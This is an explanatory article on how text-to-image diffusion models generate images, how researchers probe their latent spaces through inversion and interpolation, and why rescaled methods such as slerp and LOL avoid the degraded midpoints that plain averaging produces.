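# Mapping the latent geometry of text-to-image diffusion models through interpolation and low-dimensional subspaces

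## How a text-to-image diffusion model turns noise and a prompt into a picture

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural-network system that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. It starts from an array of random numbers and removes noise from it in many small steps, each guided by the prompt. Stable Diffusion (Stability AI), FLUX (Black Forest Labs) and Qwen-Image (Alibaba) all work this way. To learn how a model organises the pictures it can make, researchers often move the starting noise or the encoded prompt along a straight line or within a plane and examine the resulting pictures. This organisation is called latent geometry, after the latents, the arrays of numbers the model works on before it produces pixels.

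### Adding noise and predicting it

Developers train the model on real pictures that they have deliberately spoiled. In the formula that Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, use, a noisy picture xₜ is a mixture of a clean picture x₀ and Gaussian noise ε, which is an independent draw from a bell curve for every number in the picture:

xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

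The index t marks the noise level. As t rises, αₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so the picture fades and the noise grows stronger. If αₜ = 0.64, the picture has weight 0.8 and the noise has weight 0.6, so a pixel of value 0.5 with a noise draw of −1 becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2.

The denoiser is the network at the centre of the system. It receives xₜ and the noise level and returns an estimate ε̂ of the noise, and training pushes down the squared error of that estimate. Rearranging the formula turns the estimate into a guess at the clean picture:

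x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − αₜ) · ε̂) / √αₜ

If the network predicts a noise value of −0.9 for the pixel above, the estimated clean value is (−0.2 + 0.54) / 0.8 = 0.425, slightly below the true 0.5.

This x̂₀ is the predicted clean image, and it usually looks unlike any picture the model would end up producing. The mean minimises squared error, so the best possible denoiser returns the average of all the clean pictures that could lie behind xₜ, each weighted by its probability given xₜ. If a pixel is equally likely to be black or white, the prediction is grey. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* that this averaging makes predictions blurry at high noise. The early steps of generation settle the global structure, and the later ones add fine detail.

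### From noise latent to picture

Generation runs from noise to picture. The sampler, the procedure that decides what to do with the denoiser's output, first draws an array of pure Gaussian noise, the noise latent. It computes x̂₀ and then mixes that prediction with a smaller share of noise, which gives the state at the next lower noise level s. The sampler that Song and colleagues proposed, DDIM (short for the title of their paper), reuses the noise that the network has just estimated:

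xₛ = √αₛ · x̂₀ + √(1 − αₛ) · ε̂

With αₛ = 0.81, the example pixel moves to 0.9 × 0.425 − 0.436 × 0.9, or about −0.01. Neither this step nor any later one adds randomness, and the network's weights stay fixed, so the same noise latent and prompt always produce the same picture. *FlowOpt* (2025), a paper on image editing, therefore treats the whole chain of steps as a single function of the starting noise and the encoded prompt. When the model, prompt and sampler settings are held fixed, only the noise latent can vary, and the resulting function is the seed-to-image map.

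With a stochastic sampler, the starting noise no longer determines the picture by itself. DDPM (denoising diffusion probabilistic model), the older method, keeps less of the estimated noise and adds a fresh random draw at each step. For the pixel above, the same step gives 0.13 plus 0.33 times a new random number, so 0.46 if the draw is +1 and −0.20 if it is −1. Song and colleagues note that one starting point leads to highly diverse pictures under DDPM. A researcher who slightly changes the noise latent therefore cannot tell whether that change or the new noise altered the picture, unless they also fix every later draw. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) states that under a deterministic sampler, by contrast, all the randomness comes from the starting noise.

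When Song and colleagues ran DDIM from the same noise latent with different numbers of steps, 20 steps often gave nearly the same high-level features as 1,000, with differences mainly in detail. This happens because the steps approximate a continuous path. With infinitely small steps, DDIM becomes an ordinary differential equation (ODE), a rule that fixes the direction and speed of travel at every point and noise level. Lai and colleagues show that under mild conditions the ODE links noise and data smoothly and one to one. A sampler can also follow the ODE backwards to find a noise latent for an existing picture, which is called inversion.

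The ODE and its stochastic counterpart produce the same overall distribution of pictures, but only the ODE pairs each starting noise with a fixed picture. The ODE's map from noise to pictures is smooth, which rules out jumps but doesn't limit how steep the map can be. A very small change in the noise can therefore still produce a quite different picture.

### Flow matching

Recent models mostly learn the ODE more directly, by flow matching. In *Rewriting Without a Rewriter*, Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade (2026) describe the method shared by the models they study, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Qwen-Image-2.1. The noisy state lies on a straight line between picture and noise, x_σ = (1 − σ) · x₀ + σ · ε, where σ runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). The network learns the velocity ε − x₀, and the sampler moves from σ to a lower σ′ by adding (σ′ − σ) times that velocity. For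 the pixel with x₀ = 0.5 and ε = −1, the velocity is −1.5. At σ = 0.5 the state is −0.25, and a step to σ = 0.4 brings it to −0.25 + 0.15 = −0.10, which is exactly on the line.

Real trajectories bend because the network is given only the noisy image, not the picture and noise that were combined to make it, so it can only learn the average velocity over all compatible pairs. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes each step as a push towards the average of the clean images consistent with the current noisy one. The predicted clean image is therefore still available under the new recipe and can be calculated as x̂₀ = x_σ − σ · velocity.

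*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) compared 61 training formulations for Stable Diffusion 3. The plain version with straight training paths ranked below an established noise-predicting formulation, but a version that trained more often on the middle noise levels ranked first.

### The parts around the denoiser

Most of these systems run the denoiser on compressed images instead of pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the paper behind Stable Diffusion, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues first trained an encoder that compresses a picture into a smaller array, the image latent, and a decoder that turns this array back into pixels. They then ran diffusion on the image latents. According to *ImageTTS* (2026), the encoder of FLUX.2-klein divides height and width by eight and keeps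 32 numbers per position. A 1,024-by-1,024 picture therefore shrinks from 3,145,728 colour values to 524,288 numbers, and the noise latent has the same size. Some current work skips the compression. *Exploring the Design Factors of Pixel-space Diffusion* (2026), for example, applies the flow-matching formula directly to pixels.

A text encoder, usually a pretrained language model, converts the prompt into the prompt embedding, which has one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). In Rombach and colleagues' system, these vectors influence the image through cross-attention. For each position in the image, the model computes a query vector, compares it with a key vector from every token, and brings in an average of the tokens' value vectors, weighted toward the closest matches.

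Classifier-free guidance strengthens the prompt's effect. The sampler asks the denoiser for two noise estimates, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and in the form that Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing*, write down, it uses

guided estimate = empty + η · (prompted − empty)

With estimates of −0.5 and −0.9 and a strength η of 3, the result is −1.7, well beyond both. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced the method as a way to trade diversity for quality. Guidance also changes what a probe measures, because with η above 1 the predicted clean image is an extrapolation rather than an average of plausible pictures.

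The denoiser comes in two designs. The U-Net in earlier Stable Diffusion models shrinks its internal arrays layer by layer to a narrow middle and then enlarges them again, with shortcuts that carry detail across. Researchers often look for meaningful directions in the activations of that middle layer, called h-space. Later models use a diffusion transformer, which cuts the image latent into small patches and processes them as a sequence. *ResDiT* (2025) names Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX as examples of the shift. Esser and colleagues also replaced one-way cross-attention with a joint operation in which text and image tokens have separate weights but attend to each other, so the text representation changes along with the image. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes the same layout in Qwen-Image. The patch sequence in such a transformer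 keeps its length from the first block to the last, so there is no narrow middle and findings about h-space have no obvious counterpart.

### The mathematical tools, in two dimensions

A linear subspace is a flat set through the origin that contains every weighted sum of a few chosen vectors. In the plane, all multiples of (1, 1) form a one-dimensional subspace. Two noise latents, each with 524,288 numbers, span a two-dimensional subspace, which a researcher can display as a grid of pictures.

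The remaining tools are easiest to see on a toy generator that turns two input numbers, a and b, into a brightness and a redness:

brightness = 2a + 2b

redness = 2a + 2b + (a − b)²

The Jacobian is the table of first derivatives at one point, and it gives the change in each output per unit of change in each input. At a = b = 1, both of its rows are (2, 2). A step of length 0.1 in the direction (1, 1) increases a and b by 0.071 each. Both outputs then rise by 0.283, a change of total length 0.4. The Jacobian amplifies this direction by a factor of 4, more than any other, so this is the first singular direction, with singular value 4.

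The second singular direction is at right angles to the first, along (1, −1). A step of 0.1 in this direction leaves brightness unchanged and raises redness by just 0.02. The derivative in this direction is exactly zero, so the direction belongs to the null space, the set of moves that change nothing to first order. Larger moves can still have a large effect, and a step of length 1 in the same direction raises redness by 2. The null space also depends on the starting point. At a = 1.5, b = 0.5, the rows of the Jacobian are (2, 2) and (4, 0), the singular values are about 4.6 and 1.7, and the null space contains no direction at all. Singular directions are therefore reliable only near the point where they are computed, and it takes an experiment to find out how near.

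The Jacobian of a generator with 524,288 inputs and as many outputs has about 275 billion entries, so researchers estimate only its leading singular directions. Chen and colleagues do this for the function that predicts the clean image at a single noise level, which is different from the function that turns a noise latent into the finished picture.

Principal component analysis (PCA) needs only a set of points, not a generator. It finds the direction in which the points spread most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on. For the four points (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the first component runs along (1, 1) and holds 80 percent of the variance. The toy generator's first singular direction is also (1, 1), but only by coincidence, because singular directions describe how strongly a function responds to changes in its input rather than where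 points lie.

In *The Latent Color Subspace*, Pach, Bader and colleagues (2026) encoded 400 plain-coloured images with the encoder of FLUX.1, averaged each image's latent over its patches, and ran PCA on the results. Three components accounted for all the variance. The first ran from light to dark, and the other two arranged the hues in a circle. A plain colour has only three adjustable properties, so a three-dimensional family was expected. The result is informative because the family lies in a flat subspace, when the encoder could have curved it through many more dimensions.

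### Measuring how much a picture has changed

CLIP is a pair of networks that map pictures and captions into one shared space, trained to place each picture near its own caption. CLIP similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors in that space, which can represent a picture and a prompt or two pictures. Scores for a picture and a prompt fall in a narrow range, between 0.20 and 0.26 for the main variants that Esser and colleagues list, so a difference of 0.02 can matter a lot.

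The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a collection of generated pictures with a collection of real ones. It passes both through an image-classification network, summarises each collection by the mean and covariance of the network's features, and computes the distance between the two summaries. A lower score is better. On small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, Song and colleagues measured 13.36 for DDIM with 10 steps and 4.04 with 1,000. A noisier stochastic sampler scored 367.43 with 10 steps, partly, they suggested, because FID is very sensitive to leftover speckle. FID cannot grade a single picture, so it is of little use for studying what happens between two neighbouring points on a line.

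Perceptual distances estimate how different two pictures look to a person. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) runs both pictures through a classification network and compares the internal features at each location, with weights fitted to human judgements. Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Combinations of Latents in Generative Models*, count an LPIPS value below 0.05 between a photograph and its reconstruction as a low error. Because LPIPS compares features location by location, it can report a large change when an object has only moved across the frame. DreamSim instead compares summary vectors of entire pictures and responds more to layout and content. It combines several pretrained vision networks, tuned on people's choices of which of two images looks more like a third. Both measures are neural networks with blind spots, so it is worth looking at the pictures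 when one score jumps suddenly.

With a deterministic sampler, a picture is a function of its noise latent and its prompt embedding, and researchers can measure how much the picture changes when they change either one. They cannot survey the whole function, because trying just two values for each of the 524,288 numbers in a FLUX.2-klein noise latent would take more pictures than anyone could ever generate. Much of the work therefore moves the inputs along a line, which takes perhaps ten pictures, or over a grid in a plane, which takes perhaps a hundred.

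## Choosing a latent space and finding valid starting points

Interpolation requires a space and two endpoints in it. A text-to-image model has at least five spaces to choose from, and the images between the same two endpoints can look quite different depending on the space.

| Space | What changes along the line | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Noise latent | The random array from which generation starts | Prompt, guidance, sampler and network weights |
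| Intermediate noisy state | A half-finished picture at one noise level | Prompt and the remaining steps |
| Image latent | The compressed code of a finished picture | The decoder (the denoiser plays no part) |
| Prompt embedding | The vectors for the tokens | Noise latent, guidance, sampler and weights |
| Denoiser activations | The output of one layer, at one or more steps | Noise latent, prompt and weights, though later layers and steps react to the change |

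With the prompt "a photo of a dog", a line between two noise latents should pass through various photos of dogs. With the noise held fixed, a line between two prompt embeddings can lead from the dog to something else. The layout has largely settled by the middle of generation, so a line between two noisy states at that point mixes two layouts. A line between two image latents tends to give something close to a double exposure, which reflects the compression more than what the denoiser has learned.

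### Four properties of a useful space

Schaerf (2025), in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, lists four properties that people tend to assume when they talk about a latent space:

- Density: any point drawn from the space's distribution gives a picture that resembles the training images.
- Smoothness: small moves away from such a point give similar pictures.
- Organisation: distances in the space match how similar the pictures look, and points between two pictures give mixtures of them.
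- Relevance: a change in the space makes a notable change in the picture.

These assumptions come from older generators, such as generative adversarial networks, in which one short vector determines the whole picture. Schaerf argues that no single space in a diffusion model has all four properties.

She judges the noise latent to be dense, because any Gaussian draw gives a reasonable picture, but only partly smooth, because a small step can produce a completely different image. She thinks it affects only the composition and has no organisation. The prompt embedding strongly affects the picture and is fairly dense and smooth, but she finds no visual organisation in it. Her example is a line from a dog prompt to one for an astronomer riding a horse, which passes through the interior of a room. She rates the image latent worst, as neither dense, smooth nor organised, and calls its relevance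 "purely arbitrary". She does not score the intermediate noisy state separately.

Some of these verdicts are informal. Her evidence is a table of marks and a few example pictures, made by adding noise, or the embedding of "A dog", to each space. She gives no distances, so it is hard to know how short a "short move" is. The verdict on the image latent is also odd by her definition of relevance, since the decoder turns that latent directly into pixels. Pach and colleagues also found a circle of hues in the image latents of FLUX.1, which is a kind of organisation.

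The end-of-sentence vector, which the CLIP text encoder uses to summarise a prompt, presents a similar problem. Schaerf describes this vector as both especially smooth and irrelevant to the final picture. If moving a vector hardly changes the picture, the vector will look smooth whatever its geometry. The four properties are more useful as hypotheses to test by measuring a particular model than as settled facts about diffusion models in general.

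### Swapping layers inside the denoiser

The denoiser's activations are awkward to treat as one space because the network produces a new set at every step. A layer's output is also a grid of vectors, each tied mainly to one region of the picture. In a U-Net, skip connections bypass h-space, so h-space doesn't contain all the information the network uses.

To see what each layer contributes, Schaerf generated two images in parallel and inserted activations from one into the other, one layer at a time and at every generation step. In almost all the models she examined, some layers controlled structure, others content, and others surface detail and colour. No single layer determined the whole image. The important layers were late in the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, in the bottleneck and early decoder in Stable Diffusion XL, and in the decoder in Kandinsky, another text-to-image model.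 She reports the same specialisation in transformers such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.

Schaerf, Alfarano and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment more fully in *Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections*. They started two generations from the same noise latent, stored the skip connections while the model made image A, and substituted them in groups while it made image B from a different prompt. Swapping h-space had an almost imperceptible effect. Swapping the second group of skip connections out from the bottleneck gave the most coherent blend. With an elephant as A and a zebra as B, the result kept the elephant's silhouette and the savannah behind it, but took the zebra's stripes and colours. Swapping the third group produced random distortions, and swapping the outermost group had much the same effect as blending the pixels.

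They also moved part of the way, using

mixed activation = B + γ · (A − B)

which is a line in activation space. The strength of the effect varied with γ, and values above 1 pushed it beyond a full swap.

The result for h-space conflicts with earlier work, mostly on models trained on narrow datasets such as faces, in which swapping h-space changed the high-level meaning of the picture. A layer that matters in one model may therefore not matter in another. Schaerf and colleagues also admit that "content" and "style" have no precise definition, and they use "content" for the structure of an object. Schaerf's later paper lists structure and content separately, so a "content layer" in one paper may be a "structure layer" in the other.

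### Sampling an endpoint or recovering one

Valid endpoints are much easier to find for the noise latent than in the other spaces, because any fresh draw from the Gaussian distribution is the kind of input the model was trained on. The researcher can't choose the picture in advance, only generate many and pick two. Starting from a particular photograph requires inversion.

The standard method, DDIM inversion, solves the DDIM step from the previous section for the noisier state xₜ, given the cleaner state xₛ:

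xₜ = √αₜ · (xₛ − √(1 − αₛ) · ε̂) / √αₛ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε̂

This is exact if ε̂ is the noise the network would estimate at xₜ. But xₜ is the unknown, so DDIM inversion gives the network xₛ instead and assumes the estimate would be about the same.

The example pixel from the previous section went from −0.20 to about −0.01 with an estimate of −0.9. Putting −0.9 into the inverse formula recovers −0.20. But if the network estimates −0.8 at the cleaner state, the formula gives about −0.18. The next inversion step then starts from a slightly wrong value, and the errors build up along the path.

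Fixed-point methods reduce this error by feeding the new xₜ back into the network and recalculating it until the value settles. They take longer but make reconstruction far more accurate. The noise latent they recover can still be badly wrong, as the experiments below show.

### What inversion leaves behind

In *There and Back Again*, Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (2024) tested DDIM inversion on pictures they had generated from known noise latents. They averaged the 20 strongest correlations between values within small patches of each latent. Fresh noise scored about 0.04, because a finite sample always has some correlation by chance. Inverted latents were more correlated, scoring 0.155 for Stable Diffusion XL and 0.498 for DeepFloyd IF, a model that works directly on pixels. Those from a model trained only on faces scored 0.045, close to fresh noise.

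The errors were worst in smooth areas such as sky, sea and plain backgrounds. Values in a valid noise latent have a standard deviation of 1. For DeepFloyd IF, it was 0.46 in smooth areas and 0.72 elsewhere; for Stable Diffusion XL, it was 0.87 and 0.96. An inverted latent can therefore contain a faint outline of the picture, with less varied noise where the sky was.

Staniszewski and colleagues traced the fault to the start of inversion. They measured the error of each step separately, starting from the exact state saved during generation so that earlier mistakes couldn't contribute. In smooth regions, most of the error came from the first 10 percent of steps, when the picture is still nearly clean.

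*SSI-DM* (Min, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for this. A noisy picture x is the clean picture plus σ times the noise, so the noise estimate is (x − x̂₀) / σ, where x̂₀ is the network's prediction of the clean picture. Dividing by σ turns small prediction errors into very large ones when σ is near zero. If the predicted value of a pixel is wrong by 0.01, the noise estimate is also wrong by 0.01 at σ = 1, but by 0.5 at σ = 0.02.

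They also found that nearly orthogonal noise latents can produce almost the same picture. This is compatible with the one-to-one ODE because pictures with very different noise latents can differ by too little to see. In practice, a photograph has many usable noise latents, and the line between two photographs depends on which ones the researcher finds.

Pictures with little fine detail are particularly hard to invert well. In *Spectral Collapse in Diffusion Inversion*, Bourriez, Vérine and Genovesio (2026) inverted sketches and low-resolution microscope images, then used the latents to generate detailed versions. The latents kept a coarse imprint of the source, and the new pictures came out too smooth. The effect was stronger for sources with less detail. They argue that better reconstruction can't fix this, since a perfect reconstruction of a blurry picture is still blurry.

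Bourriez and colleagues disagree with Staniszewski and colleagues about the cause of the collapse. They attribute it to the training objective, because models that predict the clean image instead of the noise largely avoided it. But Staniszewski and colleagues saw similar correlations in flow-matching models, which predict velocity, so noise prediction is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

A simple repair is to skip the bad steps by adding a little random noise to the picture and starting inversion from there, as both Staniszewski and colleagues and Min and colleagues do. On Stable Diffusion XL, replacing the first 4 percent of steps in this way cut the correlation from 0.16 to 0.09, compared with 0.08 for true noise in the same test. Reconstruction became slightly worse, with LPIPS rising from 0.10 to 0.14. Min and colleagues instead saw reconstruction improve on bedroom photographs,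 where LPIPS fell from 0.606 to 0.135, though the baseline was very poor. The repair makes the endpoint depend on a random draw, so repeating the experiment requires the random seed as well as the photograph.

### Why good reconstruction does not make a good endpoint

Regenerating the original picture from its inverted latent tests the inversion only at that point, not along an interpolation line to another latent. A latent may reconstruct the picture very well because it still contains a faint copy of it, but halfway between two such latents the model receives a mixture of two faint copies, which it never saw in training.

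Bodin and colleagues show this in an extreme case. They used a single step both to invert pictures and to generate them, which reproduced the originals perfectly. But the midpoint between two of these latents produced one picture laid over the other. A classifier would not have caught the problem, because it recognised the intended class more often in images generated from averages of these latents than from averages of properly inverted ones.

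They propose testing the latent itself with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which treats every number in the latent as a separate draw, sorts the numbers, and finds the largest gap between their cumulative distribution and that of the Gaussian. The test converts this gap into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the numbers were Gaussian.

The test is very sensitive because each latent in their Stable Diffusion 2.1 setup has 36,864 numbers. A gap of about 0.01 is enough to bring the p-value below 0.001. If the values had a standard deviation of 0.9 instead of 1, the gap would be about 0.025 and the p-value below 10⁻²⁰.

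Bodin and colleagues inverted 200 randomly selected ImageNet photographs from 50 classes, using different numbers of steps. With few steps, most p-values were 10⁻⁵⁰ or lower. More steps improved reconstruction and raised the p-values towards realistic levels, so the two measures broadly agree. But many latents that reconstructed their photographs well (LPIPS below 0.05) still had extremely low p-values.

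These latents caused trouble later, when the researchers interpolated between pairs from the same class and scored the results with Q-Align, a model that rates visual quality. Choosing endpoints by reconstruction alone let through many poor pictures, and also requiring a p-value above 0.001 removed many of them. Interpolated latents tended to fail this test when the worse of their two endpoints failed it, with a correlation of 0.79 between the two outcomes.

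Other checks did less well in their comparison. Likelihood is almost useless, because the most likely latent is all zeros, from which the model fails to generate a proper picture. Checking length is not enough either, because a latent made of one repeated number can have exactly the right length and still fail. The Shapiro-Wilk test, often a strong choice for small samples, accepted several latents that were clearly broken.

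The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can also miss invalid latents, because it ignores where the values are. Sorting a valid noise latent from smallest to largest would turn it into a smooth gradient without changing its p-value. The patch correlations of Staniszewski and colleagues would detect this, so it makes sense to use both. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can be too strict as well, as Bodin and colleagues acknowledge, since a network may tolerate some departures from a Gaussian.

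Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2026) use a more direct test, which they call the self-interpolation test, in *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*. They generate a picture from a known noise latent, invert the picture to recover a latent, and take the midpoint of the arc between the two latents. Both latents give the same picture, so the midpoint should too. They ran the test on small models that generate faces, bedrooms and churches without a prompt.

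On faces, the fixed-point method AIDI had a mean squared reconstruction error of 0.00002, about 1,500 times lower than plain DDIM inversion's 0.029. But at the midpoint its error was 1.30, almost three times higher than DDIM inversion's 0.45. Its recovered latents differed from the true ones by 0.88 on average, compared with about 1 for guessing zero for every value.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that fixed-point methods reconstruct better and interpolate worse, but their results support this only for faces. On bedrooms and churches, AIDI beat DDIM inversion on all three measures. Accurate reconstruction still did not guarantee accurate interpolation, since AIDI's midpoint error on those images was roughly 1,000 to 2,000 times its reconstruction error.

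Their own method uses gradient descent in the first inversion step to search for the noisy state that leads to the clean picture, then fixed-point iteration for the remaining steps. On faces, it matched AIDI's reconstruction and cut the midpoint error to 0.14. Changing only the first step produced this large gain, which fits the other evidence about where inversion goes wrong. The method took 76 seconds per picture, compared with 1.5 for DDIM inversion.

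Bad endpoints also affect whole sets of images. Staniszewski and colleagues generated images from 20,000 noise latents, inverted the images back to latents, and interpolated between random pairs of original latents and random pairs of inverted ones. FID stayed about the same along the paths between original latents, but it got worse towards the middle of the paths between inverted latents, where the images also became less varied. Without the original noise for comparison, one could easily mistake these effects for a property of the model.

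Inverted latents can give misleading results even when only the prompt changes. With DeepFloyd IF, changing the prompt while keeping an inverted latent produced images that were closer to the source than those produced with the true noise (DreamSim distance of 0.61 versus 0.67) and that matched the new prompt less well.

### A checklist before drawing a line

1. **Fix the prompt.** An inverted noise latent belongs to the prompt used during inversion. Bodin and colleagues paired photographs from the same class and used the class name for both. When they inverted and generated with an empty prompt, the pictures in between were realistic but not necessarily related to the endpoints.
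2. **Fix the guidance strength.** They used 1.0 in both directions, which leaves only the prompted estimate. Stronger guidance makes inversion less accurate.
3. **Fix the sampler and the number of steps.** The sampler must be deterministic. Bodin and colleagues used 400 steps each way for their interpolation experiments. Matching the counts is not sufficient, as the one-step case shows.
4. **Test both endpoints.** Fresh Gaussian draws need no test. For an inverted picture, check the reconstruction, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov p-value and the patch correlations, and compare the last two with those of fresh noise from the same model. If the latent fails, use more steps or add a little noise before inverting. If the model generated the picture and the original noise is available, run the self-interpolation test too.

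## Sampling along a line between two noise latents

Averaging two noise latents, with the weight shifting gradually from the first to the second, fails in most text-to-image models. Pictures near the middle lose their detail, and Bodin and colleagues mention some that are green all over. This happens because the averaged latent is too short, and rescaling it solves the problem as long as both endpoints are valid.

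### Why the average is too short

Take two independent noise latents, x₁ and x₂, each made of D random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Linear interpolation gives

y = (1 − w) · x₁ + w · x₂

where w runs from 0 to 1. The variances of independent numbers add, and multiplying a number by a weight multiplies its variance by the square of the weight. Every number in y therefore has variance

β = (1 − w)² + w²

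This equals 1 only at the two ends. At the midpoint it is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, because high values in one latent partly cancel low values in the other.

Halving the variance is much easier to notice in a latent of 36,864 numbers, the size Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses, than in a latent of five. The squared length of a latent is the sum of the squares of its D numbers. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean D and standard deviation √(2D), or 36,864 and about 272 here. The length is therefore about 192, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Almost every noise latent the model receives lies in a thin shell of about that radius.

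At the midpoint, the latent's length is only 192 × √0.5, or about 136, which is roughly 80 standard deviations too short. At 1 percent of the way along the line, the latent is already 1.9 units, or 2.7 standard deviations, too short.

Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023), in *Norm-guided latent space exploration for text-to-image generation*, tested the effect of length alone by stretching or shrinking a noise latent without changing its direction. They used a version of Stable Diffusion whose latents have 16,384 numbers and a typical length of 128. Images got worse as the length moved further above or below 128, both by eye and on FID and classification accuracy.

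Some models can produce good pictures from short latents. *Latent Diffusion Model without Variational Autoencoder* (2025) replaces the usual compressed image latent with features from DINO, a vision network trained on unlabelled pictures. Linear interpolation between two noise latents gave smooth, high-quality pictures, while models with the usual encoder tended to degrade. The evidence is a few rows of example pictures from a model that uses ImageNet classes instead of prompts, so it is unclear how far the result applies to text-to-image models. The examples do show that the failure depends on the denoiser as well as the interpolation arithmetic.

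### Slerp and LOL

White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, described the same problem in older image generators. In a latent space of 100 dimensions, the typical length is about 10, and it drops to about 7 halfway along a straight line. White's remedy was spherical linear interpolation, or slerp, which Ken Shoemake had introduced in 1985 for animating rotations:

y = [sin((1 − w)θ) · x₁ + sin(wθ) · x₂] / sin θ

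Here θ is the angle between the two latents. In high dimensions, independent latents are nearly always close to perpendicular. For latents with 36,864 numbers, the angle is typically within about 0.3 degrees of 90. The two weights are then close to the cosine and sine of the same angle, so their squares add up to about 1 and the variance stays close to its correct value. Bodin and colleagues checked this at the midpoint with 10,000 random pairs. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the squared weights summed to between 0.987 and 1.014 in 99 percent of cases.

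Two random vectors are nearly perpendicular only when they have many dimensions. *Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation* (2026) trains a model along slerp paths, applying slerp separately to the vector at each position in the latent. These vectors have only 16 or 32 dimensions, and the angle between two random 16-dimensional vectors typically differs from 90 degrees by about 14 degrees.

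LOL (Latent Optimal Linear combinations), the method of Bodin and colleagues, keeps the straight average and divides it by its standard deviation:

z = [(1 − w) · x₁ + w · x₂] / √((1 − w)² + w²)

If one position holds 1.0 in the first latent and −0.4 in the second, the midpoint average is 0.3, and LOL divides it by the standard deviation, 0.707, to get about 0.42. A weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers is itself Gaussian, so only the variance of the average needs correcting. The division corrects it, giving z exactly the distribution of a fresh noise latent.

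The rule extends to any number of latents and any weights, including negative ones, by dividing the weighted sum by the square root of the sum of squared weights. Researchers can use it to build subspaces as well as lines. If the noise has a nonzero mean, LOL adds a term that restores the mean. Bodin and colleagues also prove that no other correction that reaches the right distribution moves the averages less, measured by mean squared distance.

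Agustsson, Timofte and colleagues (2017) had already derived this divisor for earlier generators in *Optimal transport maps for distribution preserving operations on latent spaces*. They compared it with slerp using the Inception Score, which rates how recognisable and varied a set of pictures is. On a model that generates small photographs, pictures from fresh noise scored 7.90. Midpoints scored 7.12 with linear interpolation and 7.89 with both slerp and the rescaled average. Averaging four latents instead of two lowered the linear score to 5.84, while the scores for the other two methods stayed at about 7.9.

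### The same arc at different speeds

Slerp and LOL give such similar results because they follow almost the same path. Any weighted sum of two latents lies in the plane that contains both of them and the origin. If the latents are perpendicular and equally long, both methods keep the length constant and so trace the same quarter circle. They differ only in how far along the arc they are at a given w.

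| w | Length of the plain average | Slerp: angle from x₁ | LOL: angle from x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 192 | 0° | 0° |
| 0.1 | 174 | 9° | 6.3° |
| 0.25 | 152 | 22.5° | 18.4° |
| 0.4 | 138 | 36° | 33.7° |
| 0.5 | 136 | 45° | 45° |

Slerp covers equal angles for equal steps in w. LOL's angle is the arctangent of w / (1 − w), so it changes twice as fast in the middle as at the endpoints. Under these conditions, both methods can produce the same set of images.

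The two methods part company when the endpoints are correlated. LOL's divisor assumes independence, and if the cosine of the angle between two equally long latents is c, the length at LOL's midpoint is

192 · √(1 + c)

If the two latents have a cosine of 0.1, LOL gives a length of 201, about 13 standard deviations too long. If a latent is paired with itself, the average needs no correction, but LOL stretches it to 272. Slerp avoids this error because it uses the measured angle. LOL can also avoid it if the divisor includes the correlation c and becomes √((1 − w)² + w² + 2w(1 − w)c).

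Two fresh draws are close enough to independent that this doesn't matter. It can matter when the endpoints are related, such as a latent and a slightly altered copy, or the inversions of two similar photographs. Computing the dot product of the two endpoints is enough to check whether it does.

### Why the right length is not enough

A latent made of one repeated number can also have the right length. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, a latent of all 1s has length √36,864 = 192, which is the right length. Bodin and colleagues compared a constant latent with a random one rescaled to the most likely length, using this model and Stable Diffusion 3. In both models, the rescaled latent gave a realistic picture and the constant one failed. Probability density can't be used to tell the two apart, because for this kind of noise it depends only on length.

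The model also failed on all the other broken latents they made with the correct length and an average value of zero. One was a steady ramp from low to high values. For another, they took 1 percent of the numbers in a random latent and repeated them a hundred times. For a third, they multiplied 5 percent of the numbers by five and then rescaled everything.

Slerp and LOL therefore work because they combine valid latents in a way that preserves all the statistical properties of noise, not just its length. They also preserve faults, so a defective inversion at one end affects the whole arc. When Min and colleagues repaired their inversions and applied the same slerp formula, FID along the path came close to that of images generated from fresh noise.

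### Norm-guided paths

In 2023, before LOL, Samuel and colleagues took a different approach, called Norm-Aware Optimization (NAO). It looks for a path between two latents that stays away from unlikely lengths as much as possible. To do this, it takes the negative logarithm of the probability density of each point's length and minimises the total along the path. In practice the path is a chain of about ten points that starts as a straight line. Gradient descent moves the points, while a penalty stops neighbours from drifting too far apart.

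One test inverted ImageNet photographs into noise latents, interpolated between pairs from the same class, and used a classifier to check whether the resulting images still showed that class. Accuracy was 0 percent for linear interpolation, 30.4 percent for slerp and 51.6 percent for NAO. NAO also had the best FID, 6.78 against 18.44 for slerp.

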